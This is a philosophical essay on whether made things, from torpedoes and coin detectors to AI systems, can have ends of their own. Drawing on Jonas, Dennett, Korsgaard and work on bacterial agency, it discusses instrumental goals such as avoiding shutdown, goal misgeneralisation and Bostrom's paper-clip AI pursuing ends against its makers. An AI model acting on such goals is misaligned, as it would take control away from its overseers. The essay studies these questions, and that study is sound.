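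He then supplied one, on which purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief need not be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. This account is close to Davidson's later explanation of action by an attitude and a belief. It makes purpose depend on the desire and belief behind the behaviour, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had deliberately left out.

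The car example supports their view less than they supposed. The man in the road has every reason to treat both cars alike. But when a human is driving, we think the driver wants to run him down and is using the car as a weapon. So two cars can behave identically even though the purpose belongs to a driver in one case and to something else, or to nobody, in the other. The example is fair evidence that we can recognise purposeful behaviour from outside, but it also shows that we can do so without knowing who has the purpose.

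Other critics objected that a thing can have a goal that does not exist. Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, names Israel Scheffler alongside Taylor among the critics of the 1943 account, and complains that philosophers had still not looked closely enough at feedback. Scheffler's best-known example is a cat that crouches in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but no mouse is sending it signals, and its behaviour won't end in any relation to one. A torpedo in an empty sea raises the same problem. A defender can reply that the torpedo's goal depends on what it *would* steer towards if a ship came by. This seems right, but if we accept it, we have to give up the idea that a goal is a final condition the thing actually reaches, and we need to know something about the mechanism or test it.

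The account was also less new than it looked, since Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had in 1917 already discussed thermostats and steam-engine governors in connection with purpose. Perry himself proposed that an action is purposive when it happens because it agrees with what the agent expects. A thermostat registers a temperature, but it is less clear that it expects anything.

### Jonas on having and serving

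The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that the 1943 paper rested on a single confusion between serving a purpose and having one. He made this argument in an essay first published in 1953 and later included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) as "Cybernetics and Purpose". The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it, and does so better than a shell because it can correct its course, but serving their purpose more efficiently does not make that purpose its own.

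Jonas accepts that the torpedo has counterparts of an animal's senses and muscles, and that feedback connects them. But he argues that in an animal, need connects the senses to the muscles. A fox chases a hare because it is hungry, and it matters to the fox whether it catches the hare. In the torpedo, a signal leads to a movement and eventually to a collision, but only the people involved care whether it hits. Without the caring, Jonas thinks, the collision is the torpedo's "goal" only in the sense that its movements end there. He traces need to metabolism, the continual exchange of matter by which a living thing stays in existence.

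He also had an explanation for why the confusion is so tempting. People describe machines in terms of the human work the machines take over, and then describe humans in terms of the machines. For example, a designer says that a torpedo "seeks" its target, and a theorist then describes a person seeking something as a more complicated version of the torpedo.

Jonas objected to the 1943 paper because he thought it attributed purposes too readily, not because he was hostile to purposes in nature. *Projection or encounter* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) reconstructs his view that science sets purposes aside as a matter of method and has not shown that there are none. He also held that anyone who argues against the reality of purposes contradicts himself, presumably because he has a purpose in arguing.

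The distinction between having a purpose and serving one is sound, but a thing can do both. The hired assistant serves her employer's purpose by having it as her own during the working day. The slave, whom Aristotle called a living tool, also had purposes of his own. So the fact that the torpedo serves the navy's purpose doesn't show that it has none itself. To show that, Jonas needs his further claim that only things with needs can have purposes, which is a claim about benefit. Someone who agrees that a torpedo gains nothing from hitting a ship may still think it is trying to hit it, in the sense that matters to the ship's crew.

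### What feedback establishes

During the Second World War, Allied ships towed noise-makers to draw off German torpedoes that homed on sound. A torpedo that followed one failed to do what its makers wanted. But it still turned towards the noise, corrected its errors, and would have followed if the noise-maker had moved, whereas a torpedo with a jammed rudder would simply have been malfunctioning. We can therefore use experiments to distinguish what the torpedo steered towards from what its makers built it for. We can't make a comparable distinction for a gun that someone has pointed the wrong way, because the only aim involved is the gunner's.

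Feedback seems mainly to establish that there can be a fact about which condition a made thing corrects towards, and that this condition can differ from its maker's purpose. The thing then has that condition as its own end, at least if steering its behaviour towards the condition is enough for having an end. Jonas's objection does not affect this point, because the decoyed torpedo is not serving anyone on the side that launched it.

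However, we can't identify the end precisely from feedback alone. If the torpedo works by comparing two microphones, its goal could be ships, noises, or equal signals from the microphones. The decoy rules out ships. If an engineer disconnected the microphones and fed equal signals into the circuit, the torpedo would run straight without correcting, which suggests that, strictly, it only keeps the signals equal. To call the noise its goal, we have to consider the conditions in which it normally works. Taylor was therefore partly right. We can show that the torpedo corrects towards *something* without referring to human purposes, but those purposes strongly influence what we call that end.

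Feedback also doesn't show that a thing has any stake in what it does. *The Things We Do* begins its account of feedback control with the flush toilet. The float drops and opens a valve as the cistern empties, then rises and closes it as the cistern fills. This returns the water to a certain level whether or not anyone is in the house. Rosenblueth and colleagues could say that the cistern isn't purposeful because its energy comes from the pressure in the pipe, which would make its behaviour passive. But adding a small electric pump would remove this objection, and it is hard to believe that a pump could give a toilet a purpose. A better response is to accept that the cistern has an end in the thinnest sense but deny that much follows from this. It doesn't follow that the cistern intends anything, since Davidson's account also requires a belief about how to reach the end, and nothing in a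 float valve looks like one.

### Imposed ends

Two recent writers apply the older side of this dispute to AI. Fourie uses Aristotle to argue that AI systems are complicated artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use. He wants to explain *instrumental goals*, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being shut down, which help with many other goals. AI researchers worry that a system might pursue them without being asked.

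Fourie's explanation uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary because a given end requires it. A house requires bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. A bed must be stable and roughly level, although nothing in the nature of wood makes it so. Similarly, if developers train a system to pursue an end over a long period, and resources are scarce where it operates, acquiring resources may become necessary even though no designer specified it. Fourie allows that other instrumental goals arise by accident, as when a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. He concludes that people should expect such goals and manage them, for instance by making a system plan over shorter periods, rather than treat them as removable bugs.

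Some things that serve an end are useful but not necessary. A bed has to hold a sleeper up, but more money or computing power often just helps with a task. Whether something merely useful appears depends on how the system chooses its means, so what goes on inside the system matters as well as the end somebody imposed on it.

Fourie also says that the ends of AI systems are "extrinsic in precisely the way that the bed's function is extrinsic", which goes too far. Imposing an end on a bed is a matter of what people do with it. A carpenter can decide that a bench will be a bed without changing how the wood behaves, and a person could sleep on the same bench if nobody had ever decided anything about it. But an engineer who gives a torpedo the end of following a noise has to build a mechanism into it that turns it towards the noise, and that mechanism will go on working after its makers have lost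 interest or changed their minds. Both ends come from outside, but only the torpedo comes to have its end by possession, and it does so *because* somebody imposed that end.

Calling a system's end "imposed" may not even settle where that end came from. Fourie reports that trained systems sometimes competently pursue a goal other than the one that training rewarded, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The developers caused the system to have this goal, but they did not choose it and might be dismayed to learn of it. Fourie also points out that the objectives of training, deployment, an institution and its users can conflict, so there may be no single maker's end for the system's own end to match. These cases show that an end can come from outside a system without first being anyone else's end, though they don't show that the system set its goal in the way that a woman decides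 to learn the accordion.

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Elena Popa reaches a conclusion similar to Fourie's through an argument about responsibility. She considers software that monitors a patient's mental health. When the software is uncertain, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient accordingly. Popa says this makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, and that the software's workings alone cannot explain why it makes sense.

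Popa allows that such software can have some agency. She adopts an account of minimal agency by Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires only that a system be distinct from its surroundings and act in them by itself, according to a goal or norm. She prefers this to an account by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders because theirs leaves out goals. They ask whether a system interacts with its environment, operates without direct outside influence and learns. An AI system can find its own ways of pursuing a goal and can set sub-goals, but in her view the goal belongs to the people who designed and approved the system.

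Her reason concerns both where the goal comes from and whom it serves. She contrasts AI with animals, to which biologists can attribute the goals of survival and reproduction even if the animals cannot represent those goals. If scientists built artificial organisms that reproduced, she says, the goals of the research project would explain the offspring. But she also holds that only more advanced agents, such as human adults, act in pursuit of goals of their own. In that sense, neither the mental-health software nor a dog has goals of its own, and lacking them does not make the dog a tool.

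Popa's argument is stronger on blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a *responsibility gap*, because their programmers can no longer predict or control what they do. Popa thinks the gap appears only if we forget the goals people built the machine to meet and the other norms it was supposed to meet. If a learning rover falls into a hole on Mars, its designers failed to equip it well enough for exploring. If a robot toy learns to run around the flat and injures a child, it may have been doing what its makers wanted by entertaining people, but they should have made sure it did so safely.

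This gives us a good reason to ask what the makers wanted before deciding whom to hold responsible, but the toy could still have had a goal. Suppose it had learned to chase the child and changed direction whenever the child did. A parent in the room would need to know that and would be right to act on it, and the makers would be no less responsible for building a toy that chased children.

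## Thought experiments about made beings

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich describes a sceptic who is puzzled that anyone thinks a machine could act of its own accord when its design completely determines its purpose. On this view, a Mars rover that picks its own route has agency only in the way a shopping list has meaning. The word "milk" on the list means milk because the shopper meant it to, so the list has *derived intentionality*, whereas the shopper's own thought about milk does not seem to get its meaning from anyone else. Cappelen and Dever (2025) include this charge among eight supposed deficiencies of ChatGPT that they set out to answer in *Going Whole Hog*.

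Real machines differ from people in so many ways that it is hard to tell whether having a maker is the difference that matters. In a thought experiment, we can change one thing and keep the rest the same.

### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) starts with the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. He calls it a "two-bitser" because "two bits" is slang for 25 cents. When he proposed the example as a warm-up in a discussion with other philosophers, Jerry Fodor told him it was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality.

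When someone inserts a quarter, the two-bitser goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, which we might read as "a quarter is here now". Certain worthless slugs also put it into Q. The laws of physics explain both responses equally well. Accepting the slug is a mistake only because the device's designers and owners wanted it to detect quarters.

Now suppose that someone ships the two-bitser to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material as American quarters, so the device accepts them too. In Panama, however, quarter-balboas are the legal coins and American quarters are slugs. Accepting an American quarter, which used to count as a success, now counts as an error, although nothing inside the device has changed. Dennett, following Ruth Millikan, thinks that when the switch happens depends on why the device is there. If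 the local Pepsi franchisee chose it to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it came to Panama by mistake, its first acceptance has no meaning, and it acquires its new function only when somebody sees a use for it.

The two-bitser therefore resembles the coffee cup that becomes a paperweight, because its only purposes are those of its owners. It has an internal state, but it does not steer towards anything, so no experiment could show that it was seeking quarters rather than balboas.

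### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett then imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has to lie comatose in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. This person can't count on his distant descendants to look after the capsule. He could install it somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a freeway through the site. So he puts it inside a giant robot that can move.

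The robot has to find energy, recognise dangers and make plans on its own, since its builder will be asleep. If other people have the same idea, it may have to compete or ally with their robots. It will work out secondary goals from its main one, and some of these may take a century to achieve. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission, which would put the sleeper at risk.

Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality has to say that this robot never really plans or decides anything. Fred Dretske made a partial exception, because he thought a robot could acquire intentionality of its own by learning from its surroundings, though it could not have any when first built. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning and using what one has learned, and questioned whether anything marks that line. Dennett agreed, and added that if trial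 and error in one lifetime can give a state a meaning of its own, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same for an inborn state.

Dennett's main argument is that people are in the same position as the robot. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. A body protects genes much as the robot protects the sleeper, and a brain makes decisions that genes are too slow and simple to make. If the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to preserve something else, then so are ours. A couple who decide not to have children are like a robot that stops protecting the sleeper.

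Dennett thinks that people's purposes are both real and derived. On this view, a sceptic who says that a derived purpose is never a thing's own must also say that people have no purposes of their own. If the sceptic instead accepts that a derived purpose can be a thing's own, he needs some other reason to deny that the robot has any.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the claim about survival machines as too radical, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial. He grants that there are real disputes about its importance, and those are what matter here, because biologists can agree that bodies evolved in ways that benefited genes without agreeing that anybody's purposes come from genes.

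### Can a purpose come from something without one?

One reply is that the sleeper wanted to survive, whereas genes and natural selection don't want anything. A courier can get her purpose from the person who hires her, but not from a rockfall that forces her to take another road, because the rockfall has no purpose to pass on.

Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he argues that it can still favour a feature for one reason rather than another. Hearts pump blood and make a rhythmic noise, but animals with good hearts survived because of the pumping. So we can say that hearts are for pumping although nobody planned them, much as the two-bitser in Panama is for detecting balboas because that is why the franchisee picked it. He also argues that if purposes come from earlier purposes, the series has to start with something that represents nothing. If it started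 with a mind, we would have to ask where that mind got its purposes. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett quotes a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, making a perfect machine does not require knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic described the theory accurately and that the theory is correct.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, grants that Dennett's argument does not need a plan, provided selection explains human intentionality as a programmer's design explains a computer's. But philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection explains why organisms have their traits. Elliott Sober argues that it does not, because selection only eliminates organisms. Suppose an animal is born with a useful mutation and passes it on to her daughter, while her brother lacks it and dies young. The daughter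 has the trait because of mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if her uncle had lived. Karen Neander replies that selection helps explain traits when it is cumulative, so that its results carry over from one generation to the next. Nanay points out that Dennett needs to explain only why humans in general have intentionality, not why any particular person does, but still thinks Dennett is relying on a controversial claim.

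Nanay also makes the seemingly more damaging point that our intentionality might not be derived from selection even if selection partly explains it. A drought can explain why a farmer wants to dig a well, but he does not derive his purpose from the drought. The sleeper wanted to stay alive and gave the robot an end with the same content, whereas selection gave people hunger without having any end of its own. "Derived" therefore means something weaker when Dennett applies it to people than when he applies it to the robot.

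Part of his argument still holds, since a strict requirement about where ends come from would also imply that people's hunger and their love of their children are not their own. But a sceptic could limit the objection to ends that *another agent* has set. To answer that objection, we need examples of people who have makers.

### People with makers and masters

Suppose a couple conceives a daughter to be a bone-marrow donor for their sick son. She grows up wanting to play football and hating needles. Another girl, conceived by accident, has the same wish and the same dislike. The parents' plan explains why the first girl exists, but it gives us no reason to think her wish to play football is any less her own.

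The sceptic can reply that the sleeper built his purpose into the robot, whereas these parents did not give their daughter an end. They needed her marrow, which she would have had no matter what she wanted. Suppose instead that a god makes a man and gives him a love of his children so that the children will be looked after. When the baby cries at night, the man gets up for the baby's sake. He wants the baby looked after, as the god does, and he may never have heard of the god's plan.

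Jean-Paul Sartre thought that a god who created people would be like a craftsman who makes a paper-knife, knowing beforehand what it is for. Sartre did not believe in such a god, and concluded that people have no purpose until they choose one. But even if a god had made people for a purpose, they could also have purposes of their own. In the Bible, for example, God tells Jonah to go to Nineveh, and Jonah boards a ship going the other way.

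So a being can have ends of its own even if somebody made it for a purpose, and even if its maker deliberately gave it those ends. This doesn't show that Dennett's robot has any. The girl and the father are human beings, with feelings and needs that the robot may lack, and Jonas would say the needs make the difference. But a sceptic who appeals to needs is no longer relying on the fact that somebody built the robot.

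Aristotle's slave has no maker in this sense, but his master uses him as a tool. In *Politics* I.4, Aristotle says that a helmsman's rudder is a lifeless tool and his lookout a living one, and he counts the slave as a living tool of the household. He adds that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Yet later in the *Politics* he recommends offering slaves freedom as a reward, which makes sense only if slaves, unlike rudders, want something for themselves, whatever their masters want from them.

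Using someone as a tool doesn't remove the ends he already has. The philosopher Kurt Baier made a similar point in a 1957 lecture on the meaning of life. He said it would be insulting to ask a man in livery at a garden party what his purpose was, whereas we can ask that about a gadget without insulting anyone.

In later work quoted in *Machine Intentions*, Baker mentions "robo-rats", living rats with implanted electrodes that direct their movements. She used them, along with genetically engineered viruses and batteries that run on bacteria, to argue that the difference between artefacts and natural objects is shrinking. She also held that having a maker does not make artefacts any less real than natural objects. The robo-rat is the reverse of Dennett's robot, because people steer it but did not build it, and it may still want the food on the right while they steer it to the left.

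In all these examples, the being wants something that its maker or master does not, or at least might not. The remaining case is a servant whose aims match his employer's completely. After thirty years with a family, a butler may want a dinner party to succeed exactly as much as his employer does. If the employer loses interest and goes to bed, the butler will still be upset when the soup is cold. Two parties therefore do not share a single end just because their ends have the same content. The ends are separable if one could change without the other.

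### Four tests of separability

To decide whether an end belongs to a thing or only to its maker, one could ask who set the end, whether it would persist if the maker changed his mind, whether it can conflict with what the maker wants, or whether the thing can revise it.

| Entity and supposed end | Who set it? | Persists if the maker changes his mind? | Can conflict with the maker's wishes? | Can the entity revise it? |
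|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bitser: accepting quarters | Its designers | No | No, though it can accept slugs | No |
| Broken toaster: burning toast | Nobody | The burning continues | Yes | No |
| Dennett's robot: protecting the sleeper | Its builder | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Butler: a successful dinner | His employer at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Father: his children's welfare | The god | Yes | Yes | Not at will |

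Asking who set the end gives the wrong answer about the father, and for a machine that learns, the question may have no single answer. *Machine Intentions* quotes Alan Turing's response to an objection he credits to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we tell it. Turing suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. If this worked, the machine's eventual ends would depend on its programmer, its teachers and what happened to it. Similarly, the sleeper's robot adopts century-long projects for his sake, though he never thought of them.

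Persistence is a more useful test. The two-bitser's purpose changes as soon as its owners decide to use it for something else. But a robot designed only to keep the sleeper alive would go on doing so even if he woke for a minute in 2200 and wished himself dead. A music box also goes on playing after its owner is sick of the tune, but it would just stop if someone blocked it, whereas the robot would look for another path.

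Conflict has the same weakness. Suppose a toaster has a faulty timer that keeps the bread in two minutes too long, so it burns. The maker and the owner both want golden toast, but we wouldn't say the toaster has an end of its own. If the owner sets the dial two minutes lower, the toast comes out golden, and the toaster does nothing to prevent it. If the toaster instead held the bread down longer whenever someone lowered the dial or reduced the current, we would have some reason to think it was working towards burnt toast.

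We call the toaster broken because it doesn't do what people wanted from it. Saul Kripke observed that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended. The same toaster would be working properly if its designer had wanted to make charcoal. So if a thing departs from its maker's wishes, as when an AI system departs from its instructions, that is not enough to show that it has an end of its own. We also need to know whether it would compensate for interference.

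Combining persistence and conflict therefore gives a better test than using either alone. A thing's end is separable from its maker's if the thing would keep working towards it, and adjust to obstacles, even if its maker wanted something else. The two-bitser and the broken toaster fail this test, but the butler, the father and Dennett's robot pass.

### Can an agent give up its final goal?

A stricter test would require an entity to be able to change its ends. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, points out that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, as a self-driving car does. Philosophers have usually meant something stronger, the capacity to choose one's own goal. Totschnig argues that an artificial agent could have this capacity in principle, though he does not claim that anyone could build one in 2020.

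He is arguing against several writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They hold that a rational agent would never change its final goal, the one for the sake of which it pursues all its others. Totschnig calls their reasoning the "finality argument":

1. A rational agent judges every action by how well it serves its final goal.
2. Changing the final goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
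3. So a rational agent will never choose to change its final goal.

In Bostrom's example, people give an AI the final goal of making paper clips. The AI becomes far more intelligent than they are, but keeps the goal and turns the universe into paper clips.

One objection to the argument is that people sometimes change their final goals, as when someone gives up politics to devote herself to her family. Defenders reply that evolution left human motives muddled, so she never had a single final goal. Another objection is that making paper clips for ever seems unintelligent, to which they reply that we shouldn't assume a machine would find the same things absurd as we do. Totschnig concedes that both replies have some force. His main objection is that the argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world.

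An agent's understanding of the world affects what it takes its goal to mean. Steve Petersen asked whether an object still counts as a paper clip once there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. An AI built to make paper clips would have to decide, and might stop if its answer was no. Petersen thought a precise technical definition, such as one specifying the alloy, shape and size, might avoid the problem. Totschnig disagrees, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If someone today received an old instruction to collect as much phlogiston as possible, she would have to give up or work out what its author would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.

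Totschnig also argues that an agent with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised. He concludes that we need not fear a paper-clip AI, but that we also can't hope to control an AI of human or greater intelligence by choosing its goal well.

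The argument about meaning is persuasive, but it only shows that a goal can shift as an agent learns, which could happen without the agent deciding to change it. The argument about validity has a gap. A man may agree that collecting beer mats serves no value and keep collecting them. Likewise, the AI might understand that nothing justifies making paper clips and still not care about having a justification. Totschnig needs a reason why the AI would care, and understanding what goals are does not provide one. A post on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog (2022) makes the related complaint that Totschnig projects human self-images onto AI.

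In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis disagrees with both sides. Dennis thinks the finality argument fails for a more ordinary reason. No agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, so it might accidentally change its own *utility function* (its way of scoring outcomes). Practical systems also take short cuts, such as settling for a good enough action or avoiding risky ones, so they don't always choose the action with the highest expected score. Some might even change their utility functions deliberately.

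But Dennis also questions whether an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines a system whose fixed aim is the good of humanity. It makes paper clips until it judges that there are enough, then turns to something else. Many people would call this system fully autonomous, although its highest aim never changes. Dennis allows that Totschnig probably would not, and she treats the meaning of "autonomy" as an unsettled philosophical question.

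Whoever is right about autonomy, an end can be a thing's own even if the thing cannot revise it. The father cannot stop loving his children by deciding to. If Bostrom's AI were melting down a city that its makers wanted to save, it would be odd to say that its end was still only theirs, even if it could never give that end up. Wheeler's *Autonomy* describes the fear of a superintelligence whose "self-generated goals and interests" diverge radically from ours, but people would have just as much reason to fear a goal that somebody else had given it.

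An entity's end can also change without the entity doing much to change it. If another robot talks the sleeper's robot out of its mission, the new end comes from the other robot. Totschnig's test measures how much control an agent has over which ends it has. This is worth knowing, but an agent without such control can still have ends separate from its maker's.

The sleeper's robot has an end that it could keep even if the sleeper's wishes changed, but achieving that end doesn't benefit the robot. It refuels and avoids floods only because it can't protect the sleeper if it stops working. If the capsule failed in 2200 and the sleeper died, a robot with no other end would have no reason to refuel again.

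## Evidence from biology: must an agent's ends serve itself?

Under Step 4 of the test, anything without a self-serving end is a tool. This separates a dog, which benefits from eating its dinner, from Dennett's robot, which refuels only for the sleeper's sake. Biology gives the step some support, because all undisputed agents are living things, and a living thing has to keep doing things to stay alive.

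### Things that keep themselves going

A stone goes on existing if nothing happens to it, but an animal that stops taking in food and oxygen dies and decays. Jonas thought that purposes come from this need to act in order to exist. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes an essay in which he says that the intrinsic goal of metabolism is simply to be. He also argued that an animal stays the same animal as it replaces its matter, even if nobody is keeping track. By contrast, a ship whose crew has gradually replaced every plank is still the same ship because people remember it and go on treating it as the same.

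Like an organism, a candle flame lasts only as long as it takes in new matter, but it is hard to believe that a flame has any purpose in burning. So we need to know what an organism does that a flame doesn't. Barandiaran and colleagues answer with three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

The first is *individuality*, which means the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. In a cell, chemical reactions build a membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions together. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, somebody would have to draw the observer's boundary too, and so on without end.

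*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider whether this means supplying the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still doing something. Statistical measures of influence don't settle the matter either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in almost exactly the same way. They propose this instead:

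dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions governing how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. In the third, the agent's own state changes some of the conditions during some period T. The diver, for example, pushes herself off the edge with her legs, which allows gravity to cause nearly all the motion that follows.

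*Normativity* means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of physics. A cell can fail, because its reactions have to stay within certain limits or it will die, and nobody outside the cell set those limits. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to several cases:

| System | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
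|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this helps the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Their full definition has two parts. First, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, helps at least one other continue, and would run down without the others. Second, the network must adjust its exchanges with its environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. The flame arguably meets the first part, because its heat melts the wax and the wax feeds the flame, but it fails the second because it does nothing to get more air when the air runs short.

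As Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, the three conditions do not mention being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. This makes it less clear whose benefit counts. A smoker's coffee may prompt a cigarette, and the cigarette break may prompt more coffee, so that the two habits sustain each other while the smoking ruins his lungs. Something can therefore help maintain a person's network of habits without benefiting the person.

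### What is good for a car and what is good for a horse

People also say that things are good or bad for machines, for example, that regular driving is good for a car and dirty petrol is bad for it. If that is enough for an end to serve the thing itself, many tools will pass step 4.

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who combines Aristotle's account of living things with Kant's ethics, explains why it isn't enough. Her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018), summarised in *Précis of fellow creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022), distinguishes two kinds of good. Something is *functionally* good for a thing if it helps to keep the thing able to perform its function. A *final* good is worth having or doing for its own sake, and can be the end of an action.

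A car has a functional good, but only because people want to travel in it. Korsgaard argues in *The Origin of the Good and Our Animal Nature* (2020) that what is good for an artefact therefore cannot really conflict with what is good for us. What is good for a plant can. A gardener may regret that the fertiliser is as good for the weeds as for the grass, and the sweetest corn might be bad at reproducing. On the Aristotelian view, a plant's function is to stay alive and reproduce, whatever anybody wants from it.

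Even the qualities that seem to belong to a tool alone depend on its user. *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (Korsgaard, 2025) notes that a good hammer must be heavy enough to drive the nail but light enough for a person to control. It would be useless to a fish. Korsgaard suggests thinking of tools as prosthetic devices, which are good because they make somebody else more effective.

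Animals differ from plants because they pursue what is functionally good for them. A thirsty horse finds water attractive and goes to it. The horse doesn't need any idea of preserving itself, but its likes and dislikes guide it towards what it needs. Korsgaard thinks even a simple animal must find some things welcome and others unpleasant, or its perceptions could not guide it. In her view, final goods came into the world with animals, and only conscious beings have them.

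This makes it hard to use benefit to separate agents from tools. A dandelion has a good of its own, so it isn't merely a tool, even if gardeners use it as one. But it doesn't act for the sake of anything. A test based on functional benefit would therefore wrongly count dandelions as agents, while one based on final benefit would add a requirement of consciousness that wasn't in the original test. Korsgaard's account does not exclude machines as such, however. In a passage from *Fellow Creatures* that a reader quotes under the *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, she says that a conscious machine whose feelings guided it towards its own functional good would be an animal by her definition.

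### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test of these accounts because it has no brain and biologists know in detail how it swims. It is too small to compare the concentration of food reliably at its two ends, so it compares what it senses now with what it sensed a few seconds ago. This way of moving in response to chemicals is *chemotaxis*, and it works like this:

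1. The bacterium's flagella, which are long rotating filaments, turn anticlockwise and form a bundle. The bundle drives the cell forward in a fairly straight line for about a second. Biologists call this a run.
2. One or more of the flagella reverse, and the bundle comes apart. The cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second and then sets off in a new, more or less random direction.
3. Receptors on the cell bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate. When the concentration rises, the receptors reduce the supply of a signalling protein that makes the flagella reverse. The cell tumbles less often, so the run lasts longer.
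4. Over the next few seconds, enzymes alter the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level. The receptors then respond to any further change, so the slow adjustment serves as a short memory.

The bacterium moves towards food by delaying its turns while conditions are improving, not by aiming them at the food. Suppose it swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, with half its runs towards the food and half away. If runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second, the bacterium drifts towards the food at 20 × (1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1), or 4 micrometres a second, ignoring time spent tumbling.

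In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland confirmed that bacteria make this comparison over time. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, which swims in much the same way, into a solution with a different concentration of attractant. The new concentration was the same everywhere, so no direction led to more attractant. After an increase the cells swam smoothly for a while, as if they were making progress, and after a decrease they tumbled. Barandiaran and colleagues infer that a bacterium has access only to a signal that rises and falls, not to its own movement through space.

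The bacterium can also follow a signal that does it no good. Julius Adler found in the 1960s that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, including close relatives of useful sugars. Like the torpedo that follows a noise-maker, a bacterium swimming towards one of these chemicals is still working towards something, but not the food its mechanism is there to find.

The pursuit of useless chemicals by bacteria is awkward for Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition requires an agent's adjustments to help maintain it. They define agency relative to a particular exchange with the environment, so a bacterium chasing a useless chemical would apparently stop being an agent in that respect, even though it behaves just as it does when it finds food. They could reply that an agent's adjustments need to help only in general, which would leave room for mistakes. But they also specify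 in their list of cases that the bacterium's chemotaxis depends on its metabolism, and they say in a footnote that a subsystem following a fixed rule regardless of the agent's condition is more like an outside constraint on the agent. The receptors that Adler studied respond to useless chemicals because their response doesn't depend on whether the cell can metabolise them. So the standard case of chemotaxis fits the definition less well than it first seems.

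Korsgaard's account, by contrast, counts food as the end of the bacterium's action only if the bacterium in some way experiences it as welcome, and nothing about the receptors suggests that it does. Food is still functionally good for the bacterium in a way that petrol is not good for a car, because it keeps the bacterium going for nobody else's sake.

The philosopher Fermín Fulda rejects the assumption that a bacterium must either think or be a mere automaton. In his view, agency is the capacity of a whole organism to respond to *affordances*, the opportunities and dangers in its surroundings. This capacity comes in degrees and does not require cognition, so bacteria can be agents without having beliefs. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) draw on Fulda and use a bacterium as their example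 of basic agency, which they say current AI systems lack.

A sceptic can say that the four steps above already explain everything the bacterium does. If biologists delete the gene for the signalling protein, the cell runs without tumbling and can't find food, however much it needs food. Natural selection explains why bacteria have the mechanism. On this view, biologists need to explain why bacteria behave as if they had goals, but calling bacteria agents doesn't help explain it.

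The sceptic can also point to active materials, which *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses. These are non-living things that propel themselves and in some circumstances follow gradients, avoid obstacles and move as a group. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that these materials don't rebuild themselves, but they would then be conceding that we can't recognise an agent by its movement alone.

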